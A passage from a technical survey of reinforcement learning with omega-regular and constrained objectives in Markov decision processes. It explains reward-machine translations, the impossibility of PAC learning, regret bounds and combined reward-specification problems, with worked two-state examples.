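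Alur and colleagues also describe a method with two discount factors, γ₁ < γ₂. Each accepting step earns a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁. Other steps earn nothing and multiply later rewards by γ₂. If γ₂ is very close to 1, the rewards from infinitely many accepting steps add up to almost 1, even if the steps are far apart. How close γ₂ must be to 1 again depends on P.

Methods like these may change the MDP as well as the rewards, for example by adding a sink. A translation is robust if nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the specification. Alur and colleagues prove that even allowing changes to the MDP is not enough for a robust translation to discounted reward. Their result covers any change that a program can simulate with at most one step of the original MDP per step of the new one.

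The obstacle is that a small change in the transition probabilities P has little effect on discounted values but can reverse the answer to a safety problem. In their example, one action keeps the process safe forever and the other makes it unsafe. After a change of any δ > 0 in the probabilities, the first action carries a risk of δ at every step, so the process eventually fails with probability 1. The second action then becomes optimal because it has a small chance of keeping the process safe.

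### Discounted problems with constraints

Without constraints, a program can raise γ step by step and, from some point on, have the right policy. Wagner and colleagues point out that this fails with constraints. Each constrained discounted problem has an optimal stationary policy, but in the two-state example no stationary policy comes close to the optimum when ★ may recur in at most 10% of runs.

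Suppose each ★ step earns 1 and the discounted share of ★ is capped at a tenth of its maximum, which is its share when the controller follows "always a" in 10% of runs and "always b" in the rest. At γ = 0.9 the cap is about 0.047, and the optimal stationary policy takes a in s₀ with probability 0.055. As γ approaches 1, this probability approaches 1/19. Under all these policies, and under their limit, ★ recurs forever in almost every run, although the cap was meant to allow this in only 10% of runs.

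The mixture has the same occupation measure as the stationary policy, so it also solves the discounted problem, but the problem does not rank it above the stationary policy.

### Limit-average reward needs memory

Limit-average reward does not penalize delay. To translate "reach the target", Alur and colleagues use a reward machine with two states. It gives a reward of 0 until the process reaches the target and 1 at every step from then on. The limit-average reward of a policy then equals its probability of reaching the target. For a safety specification, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

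A reward that depends only on the current transition is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with the specification "exactly one ★". In the two-state example, an optimal policy takes a once and then b forever. Its limit-average reward is the reward for taking b in s₀, because the finite beginning does not affect the average. The policy "always b" has the same average, so if the first policy is optimal for the reward, "always b" is too. But "always b" never reaches ★, so it satisfies the specification with probability 0. The proof holds even if the designer knows P.

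For prefix-independent specifications, Le and colleagues prove a similar result that does depend on P being unknown. Their example specification requires visiting states with a certain label infinitely often. The first action has one chance to reach a labelled state with no exit, and succeeds with probability p₁. The second action returns to the start with probability p₂, and otherwise leads to another labelled state, from which the process goes back to the start. If p₁ = p₂ = 1, only the first action satisfies the specification, so staying in the labelled state must earn more than looping at the start. If both probabilities are slightly below 1, the first action may fail, while repeating the second satisfies the specification with probability one. But under the second action the process still spends almost all its time in the lower-reward loop, so its average reward is lower.

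Memory alone does not solve this problem if the machine reads only labels. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine works for □◇★ in every MDP. As shown earlier, very long gaps between ★s can lower a machine's average reward to about what it gives when no more ★s occur. For any such machine, there is therefore an MDP where a policy with rare but certain ★s earns less than a policy with frequent ★s that sometimes fails. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine built for a particular set of states and actions could work.

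### A reward machine for every ω-regular specification

Le and colleagues showed that an ω-regular problem can be rewritten as a reward problem. They first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The end components of the product MDP depend only on which transitions are possible.

A controller can maximize a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component without satisfying the specification, because such a component can contain smaller ones that are not accepting. In the two-state example with □◇★, the whole MDP is an accepting end component, so a controller that loops at s₀ forever would receive the full reward even though ★ never occurs.

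Le and colleagues therefore use accepting simple end components, which permit exactly one action in each state. If a controller enters such a component and takes only the permitted actions, it visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability one, so the automaton accepts. For □◇★, the simple component consists of s₀, where the permitted action is a, and s₁.

Every accepting component contains a simple one. If a state has several permitted actions, at least one of them starts a path that reaches an accepting state before returning to the original state. We can keep that action, delete another, and remove everything the process can no longer reach. This leaves a smaller accepting component, and repeating the step eventually leaves one action per state.

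The machine uses a numbered list of simple components that covers every state lying in one. If a state belongs to several components on the list, the one with the lowest number applies. The rules are:

- The machine pays 1 for each step in a state that the list covers, and 0 for other steps.
- If the controller takes an action there other than the permitted one, the machine pays nothing from then on.

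Because of the penalty, a run can average 1 only if it eventually settles in one component and keeps to its actions. Any other run averages 0. If the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only the automaton's states and one more to record a deviation.

### Recording the transitions

Without this knowledge, the machine has to find the components as the process runs. It stores the set E of all product transitions seen so far and computes the list of simple components as if no others were possible. It also stores the automaton state and a flag that records whether the controller has deviated. A deviation stops the rewards, but a transition not yet in E clears the flag, because it may change the list of components.

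For "exactly one ★", the machine starts with no recorded transitions and therefore no components, so it gives a reward of 0. After the first ★, the automaton is in state *one*. When the controller then takes b in s₀, the machine records the loop at (s₀, *one*). This loop is an accepting simple component, so the machine gives a reward of 1 at every further step as long as the controller continues with b. If the controller takes a instead, a second ★ follows and the automaton moves to *many*. There are no accepting components there, so the reward returns to 0.

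The proof that this translation preserves optimality has two parts:

- The limit-average reward of a policy is never higher than its probability of acceptance. Suppose a run has an average of 1. From some point on, it stays in a component on the machine's list and takes each permitted action infinitely often. With probability one, it has then seen every transition that those actions can cause, so the component is a real one and the automaton accepts.
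- For every policy there is another whose reward is at least the first policy's probability of acceptance. The second policy copies the first until it reaches a real accepting simple component, and then follows the component's actions forever. Almost every accepted run reaches such a component, so the second policy earns an average of 1 at least as often as the first is accepted.

The highest possible reward therefore equals the highest possible probability of acceptance. A policy that attains the highest reward also attains the highest probability, and a policy within ε of the highest reward is within ε of the highest probability. This is consistent with the result that no robust translation to discounted reward exists, because limit-average reward is itself sensitive to small changes in P.

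The machine is exponentially large because it needs a separate state for every set of transitions that might have occurred. The product for "exactly one ★" has only six states, but with two actions in each and two possible next states of the MDP for each action, there are 24 conceivable transitions and 2²⁴, or about 17 million, sets of them. A program can create states only as it reaches them, but this doesn't change the size of the full machine. When the transitions are known, a construction by Le and colleagues takes polynomial time.

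### How the unichain property disappears

The two-state MDP is unichain, but its product with the automaton for "exactly one ★" is not. Under the policy "always b", the product stays forever in (s₀, *none*), (s₀, *one*) or (s₀, *many*), depending on where it starts, so the policy has three recurrent classes.

The product is not weakly communicating either, because the automaton can never return from *many* to *one*, and the states with *none* are not transient under every policy. The best limit-average reward therefore depends on the start state. It is 1 from (s₀, *none*) and (s₀, *one*), and 0 from (s₀, *many*).

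The linear program for unichain MDPs ignores the start state, so the translated problem needs the multichain program.

The same can happen with a prefix-independent specification. For □◇★, take the product of the MDP with the two-state automaton that records whether the last label was ★. A policy that chooses action a immediately after a ★ and action b otherwise has two recurrent classes. The controller can still get from any state of this product to any other, but adding the penalty to the reward machine removes that property too. Once the machine has recorded every transition, a flag set by a deviation can never be cleared. Le and colleagues therefore note that algorithms for unichain or communicating MDPs generally don't apply to the translated problem.

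### Why separate translations can conflict

For a constrained problem, one could build separate reward machines for the objective and the constraint. Wagner and colleagues show that this does not always preserve optimality. Their example is the version of the earlier MDP in which the controller can switch back and forth between *left* and *right*. The objective is to visit *left* infinitely often, and the constraint is to visit *right* infinitely often with probability one. A controller that keeps switching satisfies both with probability one.

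The machine for the objective may use the simple component "stay in *left*", in which case it gives no further reward once the controller switches. The machine for the constraint may use "stay in *right*" and penalise leaving that state. To meet the translated constraint, a controller has to settle in *right* forever, which gives it an objective reward of 0. Every feasible policy of the translated problem has this value and is therefore optimal, but it violates the original objective because it visits *left* only finitely often.

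There would be no conflict if both machines had used the component in which the controller keeps switching, but translating the specifications separately does not ensure this. The conflict can arise because each machine's reward is only a lower bound on the probability of acceptance. This causes no problem for a single specification, because some optimal policy attains the bound. With two specifications, the policies that attain the two bounds may differ, and the policy that solves the original problem may attain neither.

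### Letting the controller commit

Wagner and colleagues fix the translation by having the controller signal which end component it will use. They form the product of the MDP with both automata and add numbered dummy actions that stand for end components. Each product state needs at most two of these actions. One is enough if the state lies in an end component that is accepting for both specifications. Otherwise, it may need one for the objective and one for the constraint.

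The two reward machines share their memory. As before, they record the transitions seen so far, and a new transition cancels any commitment. When the controller chooses component i, the machines store i and the current specification. The controller must then take a shortest path within the component to an accepting state for that specification. If the component accepts for both specifications, the controller must alternate between them, each time taking a shortest path to an accepting state for the other one. Any other action stops the rewards until a new transition appears. While the controller keeps to its commitment, each machine gives a reward of 1 per step if the component accepts for its specification.

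In the example with *left* and *right*, the controller can commit to the component that contains both states. The machines then send it back and forth between the two states, and each machine gives a reward of 1 at every step.

In the two-state example with a 10% cap on runs, no component is accepting for both specifications. Once the controller has tried both actions, it can commit to the cycle through ★ with probability 0.1 and to the loop at s₀ with probability 0.9. The expected average reward is then 0.1 for the first machine and 0.9 for the second, which matches the acceptance probabilities. The controller makes this random choice once, and the machines' memory stores it, so the policy is stationary on the enlarged product.

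Wagner and colleagues prove that any optimal policy for this constrained limit-average problem gives an optimal policy for the original problem. On the original MDP, the controller drops the dummy actions and keeps the state of the automata and machines in finite memory.

The two-state example also shows that no translation of constrained problems can always produce a unichain product. If the product were unichain and the translated problem feasible, some optimal policy would be stationary on the product. By the 0–1 argument, ★ would recur under this policy with probability 0 or 1. But under every solution of the original problem, ★ recurs with probability exactly 0.1.

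### Restricting the specifications

Another approach is to cover fewer specifications but keep more of the MDP's structure. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues consider communicating MDPs, in which the controller can get from any state to any other, and absolutely live specifications. A specification is absolutely live if adding any finite prefix to an accepted sequence gives another accepted sequence.

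Reachability, recurrence and stability have this property, but safety and "exactly one ★" do not, since an extra ★ at the beginning can violate them. The property is weaker than prefix-independence because it only concerns adding a beginning. Removing a beginning can still violate reachability, for example, if it contains the only ★.

For such a specification, the highest probability of satisfying it in a communicating MDP is either 0 or 1. If some policy satisfies it with positive probability, the product has an accepting component, and the controller can reach a state from which it can enter that component and stay there.

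The product itself may still not be communicating. Kazemi and colleagues give the example ◇□★ ∨ ◇□¬★, which means that from some point on, either every step has a ★ or none does. Their automaton guesses which of the two will happen and can't change its guess later.

The construction adds an action that resets the automaton to its initial state and leaves the MDP's state unchanged. The product is then communicating, because the controller can return to the MDP's start state, reset the automaton, and from there reach any product state that was originally reachable. Absolute liveness ensures that finitely many resets do no harm. After the last reset, the automaton reads the rest of the run from its initial state. If it accepts, the whole run also satisfies the specification, because only a finite prefix precedes that reset.

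An accepting transition earns 1, a reset incurs a penalty, and all other steps earn 0. In a general MDP, a policy that accepts often but sometimes fails can have a higher average reward than one that accepts rarely but never fails. That trade-off does not arise in a communicating product, because the controller can always move from one recurrent class to another with a higher average. An optimal stationary policy therefore has the same average in every recurrent class that it can reach. If that average is positive, every such class contains an accepting transition, and the specification holds with probability one.

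The penalty must be large enough that a policy can't gain by resetting forever. If a policy resets once every 100 steps, a penalty above 100 is certain to exceed the reward it earns between resets. The size required depends on the lowest frequency at which a stationary policy can keep resetting, and therefore on P. So this translation avoids the exponential memory of Le and colleagues' translation but again has a parameter that the designer can't calculate in advance. Kazemi and colleagues used a penalty of 1 in eight of ten test problems, but a penalty of 150 in another.

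The guarantee also covers only policies that are stationary on the product. With unlimited memory, a controller for ◇□★ could stay among ★s for longer and longer periods, leaving and resetting in between. This violates the specification because the controller keeps leaving, but the resets become so rare that its average reward is as high as that of a controller that stays forever.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the sink-state method and the method with two discount factors, using single long runs that were never reset to the start state. They tried 200 random parameter settings for each method on each of the ten problems. On every problem, some settings of their method produced a policy that satisfies the specification with probability one. On many of the problems, the two older methods failed under all settings, as expected if a wrong move can leave the automaton in a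 state from which it never recovers. With regular restarts, the older methods worked and took about as long as the new one.

If the MDP is only weakly communicating, the specification must also still hold after any finite prefix of a run is removed, which makes it prefix-independent. For a specification φ without absolute liveness, a designer can use ◇φ, which requires some suffix of the run to satisfy φ. This can change the task considerably. If φ is "exactly one ★", ◇φ accepts every run with a finite, nonzero number of ★s, so a car that should visit the petrol station once could stop there a thousand times.

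## What can be learned when the transition probabilities are unknown?

With discounted reward, one can calculate in advance how many samples a program needs to find a nearly optimal policy, even under constraints. With limit-average reward or an ω-regular objective, no such number works for every MDP, because a transition too rare to appear in the samples can change the value from 0 to 1. The designer must then either know how long the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour or accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

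### PAC learning and regret

Given an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, a probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call such an algorithm sample-efficient if the number of transitions it samples is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The same polynomial must work for every MDP of a given size, whatever its transition probabilities.

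Regret is the usual measure for a program that learns while it is already in operation. With one constraint, an optimal value J* and a threshold θ, the two quantities to keep small are

regret(T) = Σₜ (J* − r₀(sₜ,aₜ)) and violation(T) = Σₜ (θ − r₁(sₜ,aₜ))

over the first T steps. If both grow more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to zero. The rate matters: leaving constants aside, a regret of T^(2/3) after a million steps is a loss of 1% per step, and a regret of √T is a loss of 0.1%. The two have to be reported together, since a program can lower its regret by ignoring the constraint. Violation, defined this way, also lets a surplus at one time make up for a shortfall at another, which is reasonable for battery use but not for collisions.

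### Discounted reward

Suppose that, for every state and action, the estimated and true probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most η. We can then run the true and estimated processes side by side so that they diverge with probability at most η at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the normalised discounted rewards of any policy in the two processes therefore differ by at most ηγ/(1 − γ), which is 9η at γ = 0.9. Roughly |S|/η² samples of each state and action are enough for this accuracy. This number doesn't depend on how rare some transitions are, because missing a transition of probability one in a million changes the value by at most nine millionths at the same γ.

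This error bound, which we now call ε, holds for all policies and all rewards at once, so it also applies to the constraints. The algorithm lowers each threshold by ε and solves the linear program with the estimated probabilities. The true optimal policy still meets the lowered thresholds under these estimates, so the solution is at most 2ε worse than the optimum and misses each original threshold by at most 2ε.

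If no violation is acceptable, the program raises the thresholds by ε instead. This works if some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin ζ and ε is small compared with ζ. The loss is then at most 2ε + 2ε/ζ, so guaranteeing the same bound takes more samples when ζ is smaller.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes the same two adjustments, calling them relaxed and strict feasibility, for tasks that restart after H steps. In the relaxed case, the statistical part of its regret bound over K restarts is √(|S||A|H³K), up to logarithmic factors. The average of this part per restart falls to ε after about |S||A|H³/ε² restarts.

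A discounted problem with γ close to 1 can also approximate a limit-average one, as in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025). The learned policy falls short of the threshold used in the calculation by at most the sum of three errors, which come from estimation, numerical optimisation, and the gap between discounted and limit-average values. The third error depends on how fast the process settles into its long-run behaviour. In the earlier MDP where "stay" fails once in a million steps, the policy that always stays spends half its time in each state in the long run, but at γ = 0.999 the start state's discounted share of the time is 0.999.

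### The unichain case

Singh and colleagues developed UCRL-CMDP, an algorithm for limit-average reward under the unichain assumption. It divides the T steps into episodes of T^(1/3) steps and follows one stationary policy in each. Before an episode, it computes a confidence interval around every estimated transition probability. It then searches for an MDP whose transition probabilities lie within these intervals, and an occupation measure, that together give the highest reward while meeting the constraints. It follows the policy derived from that occupation measure.

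Planning for the most favourable plausible MDP is a standard way to make a learner explore, but it fails if the constraints are only considered later. In an example from the paper, one state has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has neither. An ordinary optimistic learner settles on the action that leads to the first state most often and exceeds the cost limit forever. If the learner instead plans with the estimated probabilities alone, the estimated MDP may have no feasible policy for long periods. An earlier adaptive method by Altman and Shwartz therefore had to force the controller to explore from time to time.

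Singh and colleagues prove that expected regret and violation both grow at most as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from choosing the episode length, T^α, to balance two terms. There are T^(1−α) episodes, and each incurs a bounded loss while the process settles under its new policy, which contributes a term of order T^(1−α). Longer episodes mean fewer updates, which contributes a term of order T^((1+α)/2). The two terms balance at α = 1/3, where both are of order T^(2/3).

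The bound is also proportional to a mixing time T_M, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any stationary policy. T_M is finite only if every policy reaches every state, which is a much stronger condition than the unichain assumption. In the two-state example, "always b" never reaches s₁, so T_M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Leaving out states that a policy never visits would not make T_M finite, because a policy that takes a with probability q needs 1/q steps on average to choose it, and q can be arbitrarily small.

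A designer who cares more about the constraint can tighten the threshold by d, which lowers the bound on violation by dT and raises the bound on regret by an amount proportional to dT. With d of order T^(−1/3), the bound on expected violation can fall to zero while regret stays at order T^(2/3). But no algorithm can make both arbitrarily small. Singh and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is a problem where the regret plus the violations, each weighted by its optimal multiplier, is at least 0.015·√(D|S||A|T). Here D is the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair.

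UCRL-CMDP was tested against an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy and a multiplier at different speeds. The task was to control a simulated transmitter, using little power while keeping the average queue below 4.5 packets. Over 100 runs, the actor-critic method sometimes had lower regret, but only by letting the queue grow far beyond the limit.

### Weakly communicating MDPs

Until 2026, the best rates depended on the structural assumption. According to Yu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues had reached √T for ergodic MDPs and T^(2/3) for weakly communicating ones in 2022. Their method for reaching √T in the weakly communicating case requires solving a nonconvex problem with no known efficient algorithm.

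Multipliers are part of the difficulty, because changing one changes the combined reward the program plans for, and therefore all the estimated values. In their paper on duality, Yu and colleagues limit this effect by planning over blocks of fixed length and clipping extreme values. They obtain T^(2/3) for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, while the previous best efficient method achieved T^(3/4).

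Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, remove the changing multiplier altogether. They add to the state a number z, the shortfall on the constraint accumulated so far, and pay the reward

r₀(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the shortfall after the step. The function Φ is zero when there is no shortfall, then rises quadratically, and beyond some point linearly. A further violation therefore costs more when the shortfall is already large, much as under a rising multiplier, but the reward function itself never changes. The linear part keeps the penalty per step bounded. Over a whole run the Φ terms cancel except for the last, so the total is the original reward minus Φ of the final shortfall. The program can update z exactly, so it still has only the original transition probabilities to estimate.

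The resulting algorithm is efficient, and with high probability its regret and constraint violation grow as √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. It also covers unichain MDPs, since these are all weakly communicating, provided some policy exceeds the threshold.

| Assumption | Algorithm | Regret and violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Chen and colleagues | √T |
| Unichain, with finite T_M | Singh and colleagues | T^(2/3) |
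| Weakly communicating, linear | multipliers with clipping, Yu and colleagues | T^(2/3) |
| Weakly communicating, finite | shortfall in the state, Yu and colleagues | √T |

The last result requires that the program be given the margin by which some policy can exceed the threshold, and the spans of the optimal policy's reward and constraint. The span is the largest difference in total long-run advantage between two start states. An optimal stationary policy must also exist, which excludes the earlier problem with "stay" and "switch", where stationary policies only approach the optimum. "Efficient" here means polynomial. The computation takes on the order of |S|²|A|T^(5/2) operations for T steps, or 10¹⁵·|S|²|A| for a million steps.

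For problems too large for such tables, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops average-constrained policy optimisation (ACPO), a deep-learning method. ACPO improves the policy in small steps, using a bound on how much each step can change the average reward and cost. The discounted version of this bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1, so ACPO uses one that depends on how quickly the Markov chains mix. In Agnihotri's experiments, ACPO did better overall than PPO and ATRPO, two standard methods adapted to constraints with multipliers. With five runs per task, however, small differences could be due to chance.

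### Why ω-regular objectives are not PAC-learnable

Yang and colleagues start with a simple task in which a controller must eventually get from a start state to a goal. With probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a trap; otherwise, either action returns the controller to the start. In a second MDP, the two actions swap roles. In each MDP, always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability one, however small p is, while always choosing the wrong one reaches it with probability zero.

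Until the program has seen a transition out of the start state, its samples look the same in both MDPs. No policy reaches the goal with probability above 1/2 in both, so for small ε the program fails in at least one of them at least half the time. The probability that N samples contain no such transition is at least (1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee therefore requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for all MDPs.

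The same construction works for every LTL formula except finitary ones, whose truth is settled after a fixed number of steps, such as "★ at each of the first two steps". For □◇★, for example, the start state and the trap have no label, and the goal repeats ★ forever. Yang and colleagues prove that only finitary formulas are PAC-learnable.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety specifications, using a guarantee that limits how often the algorithm's current policy may be far from optimal. Suppose an algorithm guarantees at most N such steps. They choose two MDPs that require different actions and differ only in transitions so rare that, with probability at least 0.9, none occurs in the first 2N + 1 steps. The algorithm would then need a nearly optimal policy for more than half of those steps in each MDP. Because its observations are the same in both, at some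 step a single policy would have to be nearly optimal for both, which is impossible.

This argument does not apply to discounted reward, because early steps determine nearly all of the value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this to objectives where finitely many early steps determine the value to any desired accuracy and a program can compute how many steps are needed.

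### Limit-average reward has the same defect

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses one example for both formalisms. A controller should stay in its start state forever. Action a always stays there, but each use of action b leaves permanently with probability p. Always choosing b has value 1 if p = 0 and value 0 if p is positive, whether the objective is a safety formula or the limit-average of a reward of 1 per step in the start state.

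That MDP is multichain, but the same problem can occur in a unichain MDP. In the task with the goal and the trap, suppose that both return to the start with probability p per step and that the reward is 1 per step at the goal. The MDP is now unichain. The right action has a limit average of 1/2 and the wrong one 0, but a program still has to wait for a rare transition to tell them apart. This is consistent with the regret bounds above, because they contain quantities that grow as p shrinks, such as the span, which is 1/p here.

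A bound on the ε-return mixing time restores the guarantee. This is the number of steps a policy needs before its average reward is close to the limit. Kearns and Singh introduced it for this purpose in 2002, as Perez and colleagues recount. The bound determines how long the program should try a policy before judging it, and the number of samples becomes polynomial once the bound counts as a parameter.

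### A PAC bound with the recurrence time

An ω-regular objective has no reward to average, so Perez and colleagues measure the ε-recurrence time instead. For a Markov chain, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some recurrent class twice. By then, one can usually tell which states the run will keep repeating. For an MDP, the ε-recurrence time is the maximum over all deterministic stationary policies.

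The ω-PAC algorithm works on the product MDP and takes a number of steps T as input. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has sampled the pair k times. Until then, it assumes that the pair leads to certain acceptance, which steers the planned policy toward unknown pairs. It computes an optimal policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps from the start state, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an unknown pair within T steps.

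With k of order |S|²T²/ε², the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm's current policy is more than 9ε from the optimum for at most about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps. Both figures omit logarithmic factors.

If T is unknown, the smallest positive transition probability p_min gives an upper bound on it:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

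For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the number of steps is about 740 billion, because the worst case is a single path of ten unlikely transitions.

Even with a small T, the constants are large. Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a grid whose product has 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each of the 48 state-action pairs, and this guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. In a second test, far fewer samples were usually enough, so the bound is probably very loose.

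*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses prior knowledge of the same kind to bound regret. The regret of an episode is a gap in satisfaction probability, so it is at most one, and any algorithm's regret after K episodes is at most K. The paper gives the first algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K. It first handles the task of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, and sets a deadline for each episode so that a run that makes no progress cannot last forever. For general LTL formulas, the algorithm must first learn which transitions are possible, which requires a known positive lower bound on their probabilities.

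### Learning in the limit

Without any prior knowledge, a program can still produce a sequence of policies that eventually become optimal. Alur and colleagues had left open whether this is possible for all LTL specifications. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that it is, by applying a learner to the limit-average reward problem that its translation produces.

The learner, Algorithm 1 in that paper, solves a sequence of discounted problems with any PAC method. Round k uses discount factor 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. As the discount factor approaches 1, the discounted sum of any policy with a suboptimal limit average falls further below the optimum, while the permitted error shrinks. Since there are only finitely many deterministic stationary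 policies, every successful round from some point on returns a policy with the optimal limit average.

For this to work, the discounted method must return deterministic policies, because a randomised policy that takes a bad action with probability 1/k² in round k could be accurate enough in every round without ever being exactly optimal. The proof makes no assumption about recurrent classes, which is essential because the translation usually produces a multichain MDP. But nobody can tell from the samples whether the learner has reached the round from which all its policies are optimal.

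Raising γ in this way does not work for constrained ω-regular problems, where the discounted solutions may converge to the wrong policy. Wagner and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities instead. Their algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often, for example by acting at random with regular restarts. After k transitions, it solves their linear program over end components with the estimated probabilities. They show in Theorem 3 that, with probability one, both the violation of the constraint and the loss on the objective tend to zero as k grows.

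The samples never contain an impossible transition, and after finitely many steps they contain every possible one. From then on, the program has the correct end components, and only the numbers in the linear program are slightly wrong. Until then, a single missing transition can make a policy worthless, and since even the unconstrained problem is not PAC-learnable, there can be no bound on how long it takes to see every transition. If p is exactly the highest achievable probability of satisfying the constraint, estimates will keep falling just below p and make the estimated problem infeasible, so an implementation would need a small tolerance that shrinks over time.

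### Experiments with model-free learners

Many programs for ω-regular objectives learn action values directly from rewards, without estimating the transition probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues applied one such method, Differential Q-learning, to their average-reward translation of absolutely live specifications. With settings tuned by hand, it found optimal policies on all ten test problems in at most 17 seconds, in a single run without restarts. The two older discounted translations, run with restarts, took 20 and 10 seconds on a small frozen-lake grid, where the new method took 1 second. On a double grid with 1,296 states, the older translations took about 3 seconds and the new method took 16.

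Yang and colleagues ran several older learners, including one with two discount factors, on the task with the goal and the trap. They varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and repeated each combination until they could reliably estimate how often the learned policy was within 0.1 of the optimum. For every p, this success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. Someone who does not know p therefore cannot tell whether a given number of samples is enough for a high success rate.

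## Can rewards and ω-regular requirements be combined in one problem?

Yes. A controller can maximise a reward among the policies that meet an ω-regular requirement, and in most versions of the problem a program can compute the best achievable value in time polynomial in the size of the product MDP. But often no policy with finite memory attains that value, and sometimes no policy does. Much depends on how strictly the requirement applies. It may have to hold:

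- with probability at least p;
- with probability one, or almost surely;
- on every possible run, or surely. This includes runs that have probability zero, such as the one in which a fair coin lands tails forever.

### Revisiting a costly state

In the two-state example, suppose every step outside the ★ state earns 1, and ★ must occur infinitely often with probability one. Each visit to ★ loses a reward, so the controller should visit ★ as rarely as possible. A stationary policy that takes a with probability q has a limit-average reward of 1/(1 + q). This tends to 1 as q tends to 0, but at q = 0 the process never reaches ★. Policies with finite memory cannot achieve 1 either, because whatever recurs under such a policy has a positive long-run share, as in the example with *left* and *right*.

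A controller with unlimited memory can attain exactly 1, for example by visiting ★ only around steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Křetínský, 2021) gives a randomised version, in which the controller visits ★ at step t with probability 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, the controller visits ★ infinitely often with probability one, but the fraction of steps spent at ★ still tends to zero. The MDP is unichain, so constraints on limit-average rewards alone would never have required memory.

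A requirement to revisit a state therefore doesn't lower the achievable average reward if the controller can always get back to that state, but a requirement to stop visiting a state can reduce the average to zero. For example, if ★ steps earn 1 and other steps earn 0, "always a" averages 1/2, but any run that satisfies ◇□¬★ averages 0.

The controller needs unlimited memory only if it must attain the limiting value. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, study the probability that a run meets an ω-regular requirement and also has an average reward strictly above a threshold. They prove that in every finite MDP, some randomised stationary policy maximises this probability (on the product, if the requirement needs an automaton). With a threshold of 0.99 in the example, q = 0.01 is enough, since 1/1.01 ≈ 0.9901. A deterministic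 controller must count to 100 between visits, and in general it may need exponentially many memory states. If the average must instead be at least 1, even a randomised controller needs unlimited memory.

### Discounted reward

With discounted reward, no policy is optimal in the example, even with unlimited memory. A first ★ at step n loses (1 − γ)γⁿ, which is positive for every n, so the controller always does better by waiting longer. But the loss soon becomes negligible. At γ = 0.9 and n = 100, it is less than three millionths.

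Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, prove that for every ε > 0, some policy meets the requirement with probability one and comes within ε of the best discounted reward. The proof assumes nothing about recurrent classes. Their algorithm first removes all states from which no policy meets the requirement with probability one, and all actions that might lead to them. The controller then follows a reward-maximising policy for k steps, and after that a policy that meets the requirement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching reduces the discounted reward by at most γᵏ, so at γ = 0.99, switching after 459 steps is enough for ε = 0.01.

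This policy is deterministic and has finite memory. Zeitler and colleagues also show that the stationary policy with the same occupation measure works, although converting a policy this way can change the probability of acceptance in general. On the product MDP, the requirement is to visit certain target states infinitely often. Suppose the stationary policy could get trapped in a set of states without a target. Inside that set, it uses only actions that the original policy also uses there at some point, and all of them stay inside the set. The original policy would then get trapped too, which is impossible because it meets the requirement with probability one. Either policy takes polynomial time to compute.

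For learning, Zeitler and colleagues turn the problem into an ordinary discounted one. A late visit to a target state moves the run to a "success" level with a small probability, much as in the sink-state method described earlier. A run that does not reach this level by a deadline incurs a penalty. Suitable parameters again depend on the transition probabilities.

In three simulated tasks with aircraft following a leader, the learning method PPO with these rewards met the requirement in every test episode. In the hardest task, two aircraft had to keep entering the same region without colliding. Soft actor-critic, another standard method, never succeeded in this task with the same rewards, and constrained policy optimisation succeeded in 12% of episodes, though with about a quarter of the training. Test episodes are finite, so success in this task is only a proxy for visiting the region infinitely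 often.

### When every run must comply

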